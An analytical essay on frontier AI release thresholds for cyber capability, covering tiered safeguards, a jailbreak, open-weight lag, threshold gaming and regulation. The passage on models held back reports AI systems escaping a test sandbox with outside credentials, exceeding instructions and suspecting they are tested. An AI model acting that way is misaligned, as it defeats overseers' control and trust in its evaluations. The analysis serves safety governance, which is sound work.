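The developer can also reduce residual risk by giving different users different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company made Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. When a Fable user asks about a restricted topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic knew its cautious safeguards would catch some harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

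This design gives the public most of the model's abilities without its most dangerous ones. A blocked user still gets an answer, but without the extra help the newer model could provide. The design depends on Fable's classifiers because the underlying model still has its full abilities.

Within weeks of this arrangement, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, as Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The models returned around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That result covers only one known technique. Classifiers also can't fully separate attack from defence, because anyone who has a model repair a program can see from the repair where the flaw was.

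By November, Anthropic had made the safeguards less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, although Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. If they are, well over half of the cyber requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit development.

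Organisations that need the full model for such work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 only through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers benefit from the stronger model but cannot ask it for whatever they like.

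OpenAI likewise changes what one model will do according to who is using it. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Approved users can get Daybreak Blue, a setting for defensive work, but individual members must first turn on stronger account security. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed various tasks with and without it:

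| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. On a separate set of requests for advanced cyber work of any kind, it fully completed only 3.5 percent, so even vetted users don't get full help with every request.

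These figures show why vetting matters so much, since an attacker who steals a Daybreak Blue account no longer needs a jailbreak for many tasks. If OpenAI approved 10,000 accounts and attackers controlled one in 1,000, they would have ten accounts on which the model completes most requests for this kind of exploit. OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts in its threat model, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. A safeguard standard should therefore set a limit for each type of access, since a test of the public version would miss this risk.

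### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The main reason to accept some residual risk is that these models help defenders. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for flaws in Firefox. One of its engineers, quoted by Help Net Security, said the remaining bugs had become rarer and harder to spot with every round, yet Mythos 5.2 scored about twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on measures of vulnerability discovery. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

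Both companies were well placed to benefit because they could fix the software themselves. Most organisations have to wait for a supplier to write a patch and then install it, which has long taken weeks or months, according to Just Security. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Counts of discovered vulnerabilities therefore overstate defenders' gains, because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

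Giving defenders early access to a model protects more computers when patches are installed quickly. Suppose defenders get the model three months before attackers do and immediately release a patch for a flaw. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the patch each month, about 13 percent are still exposed when attackers get the model. If only half install it over the full three months, 50 percent are still exposed.

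Defenders may also lose little if they have to use a slightly weaker model for some tasks. On a test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. The gap could be larger for unknown flaws, because either model's training data may have included information about the published ones. This evidence favours early access for the people who maintain important software. It gives weaker support for letting everyone use a model to develop exploits, because that helps attackers much more than it helps organisations that are slow to patch.

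### If others already have the capability

A developer may argue that releasing a model adds little risk because attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. The argument is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is available, because its developer can't enforce any safeguards. A rival's model with strict safeguards and account checks gives attackers a poor substitute, even if it scores as well on tests.

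In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If that is right, the argument is usually wrong when a new frontier model comes out and becomes correct a few months later. Amodei, cited by Mathur, says that leading US companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. His figures cover overall progress, so they are less useful for a decision about cyber capabilities.

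The delay limits how long a developer's restrictions can protect people. In the invented example, the model would still add $280 million a year in harm with safeguards in place. If an equally dangerous open-weight model appeared after four to seven months, withholding the developer's model until then would prevent about $93 million to $163 million in losses. After that, attackers could use the open model whatever the developer did.

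Those months are still valuable if defenders use them. If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, a four-month head start leaves 6 percent exposed and a seven-month one leaves less than 1 percent. At the slower rate, 40 percent are still exposed after four months and 20 percent after seven.

A release can also shorten the delay. Help Net Security describes Anthropic's concern about illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. If distillation helps open-weight developers catch up, a frontier developer can't assume they would have made the same progress without the release.

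A more serious problem is that each developer can justify its release by pointing to the previous developer's. Suppose seven developers release models in turn, and each adds $100 million a year in expected harm compared with the models already available. No single release exceeds the tolerance of $500 million, but together they add $700 million. The developers could avoid this by comparing every model with those available on a fixed date and sharing one limit on the total added harm.

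Anthropic makes a different version of the argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, careful developers would fall behind careless ones, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this lets the company keep up with its rivals even when a release would be unsafe, and commits it to restraint only while it is in the lead. The objection is serious because companies can easily disagree about who is leading. Anthropic's concern about careless rivals is also real, but it supports rules that bind every developer more than it supports any particular release.

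### Models held back over their behaviour

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the second threat pathway. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halt under 28 September 2026 and reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Vetting customers would not have solved this, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm while working for an honest user. A capability threshold would not have revealed the problem either, since two equally skilled models can differ in how reliably they stay within limits.

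Developers can measure such behaviour, but the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The rate fell sharply, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The only exception was Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

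On 30 November, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic, and news reports partly conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes between Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models and its decision to move the start of training for its next one from November to January. The six-week delay applies to the training. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first.

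The pause in releases was about misuse. Anthropic had found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Three weeks earlier, it had released Fable 5.2 to everyone with classifiers it considered robust. These positions are compatible because safeguards that are good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. If a new model in the invented example added $1.4 billion in harm instead of $700 million, safeguards that stopped 60 percent of it would leave $560 million, and the developer would have to hold the model back.

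Anthropic also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, a precaution against both misuse and the model's own behaviour. Amodei said the company could delay the start of training further if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the work is finished. The delay is probably genuine, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But only Anthropic can judge whether its work meets the standard for ending the delay.

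## Making the threshold checkable and hard to move

A release threshold, like the standard for ending Anthropic's training delay, is hard to check unless outsiders can compare the published rule with the published evidence. The developer also has to keep the rule the same between writing it and testing the model.

### How a criterion in words moves

A developer can reinterpret a threshold written in words after seeing the results. A company that interprets OpenAI's Critical definition only then could pick any of the sixteen versions counted earlier. Its choice needn't be dishonest, because people who have spent months on a model may believe that by "hardened" they always meant something stronger than the target the model has just broken into.

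A developer can also move a threshold by rewriting its definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, revised 2026) compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 replaced them with a single general definition. The new version also lets the company justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. If those competitors lower their standards, Google DeepMind's effective threshold moves too, even if the framework's text stays the same.

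xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber ones, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Grok 4's results may have had nothing to do with the change. But without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether xAI had found a flaw in its thresholds or had found them inconvenient.

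Companies can avoid that suspicion by explaining their reasons. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its policy, it published its reasoning at length, so critics could at least dispute that reasoning.

### How a developer can pass a numerical test

Numerical criteria are harder to reinterpret than verbal ones, but a developer can choose a test on which its model is unlikely to reach the danger threshold. If the rule had been that a model is too dangerous once it solves one of Irregular's Elite challenges, Astra would have been judged safe because it solved none of them, even though it solved 39 percent of the Hard ones.

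Weak testing has a similar effect. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent on recent browser flaws with a tight limit on each run, and 11.5 percent with fewer limits. It would have exceeded a 10 percent cut-off only in the test with fewer limits.

A developer can also repeat a test and report the most reassuring result. In the earlier example, a dangerous model that succeeds half the time has a 38 percent chance of scoring below five successes in ten runs. If the developer repeats the ten runs three times, the chance that at least one set looks safe is about 76 percent (1 − 0.62³).

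A developer can legitimately retire a saturated test, but the threshold then has no number until a replacement is chosen, and by then the developer may know how its next model performs. A developer can also drop a number without replacing it, as OpenAI did with its twofold time saving.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest score may not predict what they do in use.

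### How existing frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

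The scores are lowest where a framework would need numbers:

| What the framework should state | Best score | Developers at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| The harm it won't tolerate, at least in words | 75% (Meta) | 0 |
| Harmful scenarios with numerical probabilities | 10% (OpenAI, Meta, Magic) | 9 |
| Tolerated risk with both severity and probability in numbers | 0% | 12 |
| Numerical thresholds for signs of risk, such as capability | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) | 4 |
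| Numerical standards for safeguards against misuse | 10% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 10 |

Even the 10 percent marks for scenarios with probabilities are generous. The graders wanted, for example, a chance below 1 percent of more than $500 million in economic damage a year. OpenAI got its mark for a definition of severe harm that gives figures for deaths and damage but no probability. Meta got the same mark for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks.

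Small differences between scores mean little. Like OpenAI, xAI put numbers on catastrophic harm without giving a probability, but xAI scored 0 percent and OpenAI scored 10 percent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that grading involves judgement. They worked at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. They graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a developer could score well with a numerical threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. The grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

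To estimate what is already feasible, the graders combined the best score any developer had achieved on each criterion. The result was 54 percent, three times the median. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and thresholds, the combined score was only 39 percent. Developers could improve their governance by copying one another, but they have much less to copy for numerical thresholds.

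A low score isn't always a criticism. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company learn from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. Vague, changeable commitments can suit a company that is still working out which tests are useful, but they are a poor basis for a release decision, because the public bears much of the risk and has only the framework to judge it by.

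### Fixing the rule before the test

The simplest remedy is to publish the rule, including the test conditions and the cut-off, before anyone tests the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. The drawback is that the developer may later think the rule is wrong and have to either apply it anyway or publicly depart from it. Anthropic faced this problem when it switched to what it considered a better test than the one its policy described.

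A developer that can't reveal its rule before the assessment can still prove afterwards that the rule didn't change. Before the assessment, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the document that contains the rule, and then release the document afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the code, which would almost certainly differ if the developer had altered a single character. The document should include a long random string, or someone could find the cut-off early by computing the code for each likely value. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't let outsiders criticise the rule in advance. It also works only if the developer publishes a single fingerprint, since a developer that published ten could later reveal whichever document suited it.

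The test tasks can stay private even when the rule is public, which keeps the answers out of training data. Somebody has to build and protect the tasks, and outsiders must trust that they are relevant and difficult enough. Private tasks also run out, since a set of 60 lasts for only three models if evaluators use 20 new ones for each. Publishing the used tasks afterwards would let other researchers judge their quality.

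Assessors still need the power to overrule a misleading score. They should record the verdict based on the score alone, why they departed from it, who decided, and what evidence would change their minds. Recording who decided would be useful at OpenAI, where leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse their decision. Written reasons take time and may expose a company to lawsuits if an override turns out badly, but they also reveal patterns. If overrides were equally likely to favour release and restriction, the chance of eight in a row favouring release would be 1 in 256.

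A rule also needs a timetable for revision, so that the developer doesn't revise it only when a model is about to cross. Changes should apply to the next model and not to one already in testing. When a test needs replacing, the developer can run several older models on both versions to carry the cut-off over. Here is an invented example in which the old cut-off was 50 percent:

| Model | Old test | New test |
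|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 45% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 30% |

The old threshold lies a third of the way from model B's score to model C's. The same point on the new test is 20 percent. If the developer chose 40 percent instead, model C would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and anyone could see that the developer had relaxed the rule. The developer might have a good reason for the change, but it would have to explain it.

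Running tests side by side is expensive. The sample specification allowed $10,000 per attempt, with ten attempts on each of 20 targets, or up to $2 million per model, so testing three older models could cost $6 million. Using fewer targets for the comparison would reduce the cost but make the cut-off less certain. The method also fails if the developer waits too long. If all three models scored 99 percent on the old test, the developer could not use their scores to set the new cut-off.

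### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require every signatory to assess the risk of cyber offence. For that risk, signatories must define "measurable" tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

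Signatories must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is. They must include a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that users bypass.

None of this requires a number. The Code doesn't define "measurable" or set a cut-off, and it allows risk estimates in words such as "moderate". OpenAI called the tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework "measurable thresholds" without giving them scores, and nothing in the Code's wording clearly rules that out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they must choose beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

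Other parts of the rules are quite precise. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most regulated class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code's provisions on protecting models against theft describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Regulators could describe the attacker in a release threshold the same way.

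The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that it would cover about five to 15 companies, but they warned that the law's figure for training computation could take in hundreds of models within a few years. That is a good reason to make developers publish and update their own cut-offs instead of fixing one for everybody in law.

The Code is stricter about changes. Every new version of a framework needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. At least once a year, the developer must review whether the framework is still adequate and report any failures to follow it. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it. For each model, the office receives the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the case for release would no longer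 hold. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the regulator can check far more than the public can.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set the thresholds or require them to be numerical. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

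This arrangement may discourage companies from writing precise rules. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that a company had ignored a cut-off of ten systems out of 20, but would have trouble proving that it had misjudged "many". The maximum fine for one violation is also only half the possible cost of running the sample test on one model. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules works better if it also sets a minimum standard for how specific those rules must be.

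Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. If a release threshold is numerical, an auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and applied its cut-off, but if the criterion is in words, the auditor has to accept the company's interpretation or substitute another.

### Outside evaluators

Unlike auditors who only read documents, outside evaluators can test the model themselves. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62 to 87 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk. Ninety-eight percent thought such audits were technically feasible.

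Test results depend on what evaluators can access. Under the EU Code, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe. That access must cover the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Evaluators who can test only the public version might mistake a refusal for a lack of skill.

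Evaluators also need enough time. Astra worked on the browser for 41 hours. An evaluator with two days' access could have finished only one attempt of that length, unless it ran several at once, and one failed attempt would have been almost no evidence of safety.

Evaluators must be free to publish unwelcome findings, as Irregular did when it reported that Astra's success didn't extend to fully hardened targets. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded promised not to interfere with outsiders' reports. The EU Code normally prevents a developer from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. That is enough time to fix a dangerous flaw, but the public may have lost interest in the release by then. Anthropic's earlier policy promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, so it could pass a review with a badly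 chosen threshold.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Someone present throughout development could notice a discarded test or a threshold that changed after a bad result, neither of which would appear in a system card. But to rely on these pledges, the public would need to know which models and records the evaluators can see, whether they can publish without permission, and who can dismiss them. Evaluators who share an office with a development team for months may also become reluctant to embarrass it.

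Every outsider with access to an unrestricted model adds a risk of leaks, and thorough tests can delay a release. The risk and delay are easier to justify for a model close to a severe threshold than for a small update to a model that evaluators have already examined.

### Should exact cut-offs be public?

An exact cut-off gives attackers very little help, although developers can object to publishing one on those grounds. Attackers who know that a released model may exploit at most nine of 20 unnamed products could learn more by using the model. The objection is sound for some other details. A list of products that a model has broken into would point criminals to flaws that users may not have patched, and a description of what triggers a classifier would help them avoid it.

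OpenAI's biology cut-offs weaken the objection, because the company also worries about catastrophic misuse in biology. It published them alongside Astra's results, but nothing in the figures suggests that publishing them a month earlier would have been more dangerous.

A developer might game a public cut-off by training or testing a model until it scores just below the line. But the developer knows its own cut-off even if it is secret, so secrecy mostly hides the gaming from outsiders. If the cut-off is public and three models in a row score one point below it, readers will notice. A stronger objection is that competitors will treat a published cut-off as permission to build anything below it. A safety margin reduces that risk, as does a rule letting assessors restrict a model that scores below the line but looks dangerous for other reasons.

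The most sensible approach is to publish the cut-off, the number and types of targets, the budget and the override rules, but share the names of the targets and tasks only with evaluators and regulators. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and the consistency of the decision, though they would still depend on the evaluators to tell them whether the targets were really hardened.
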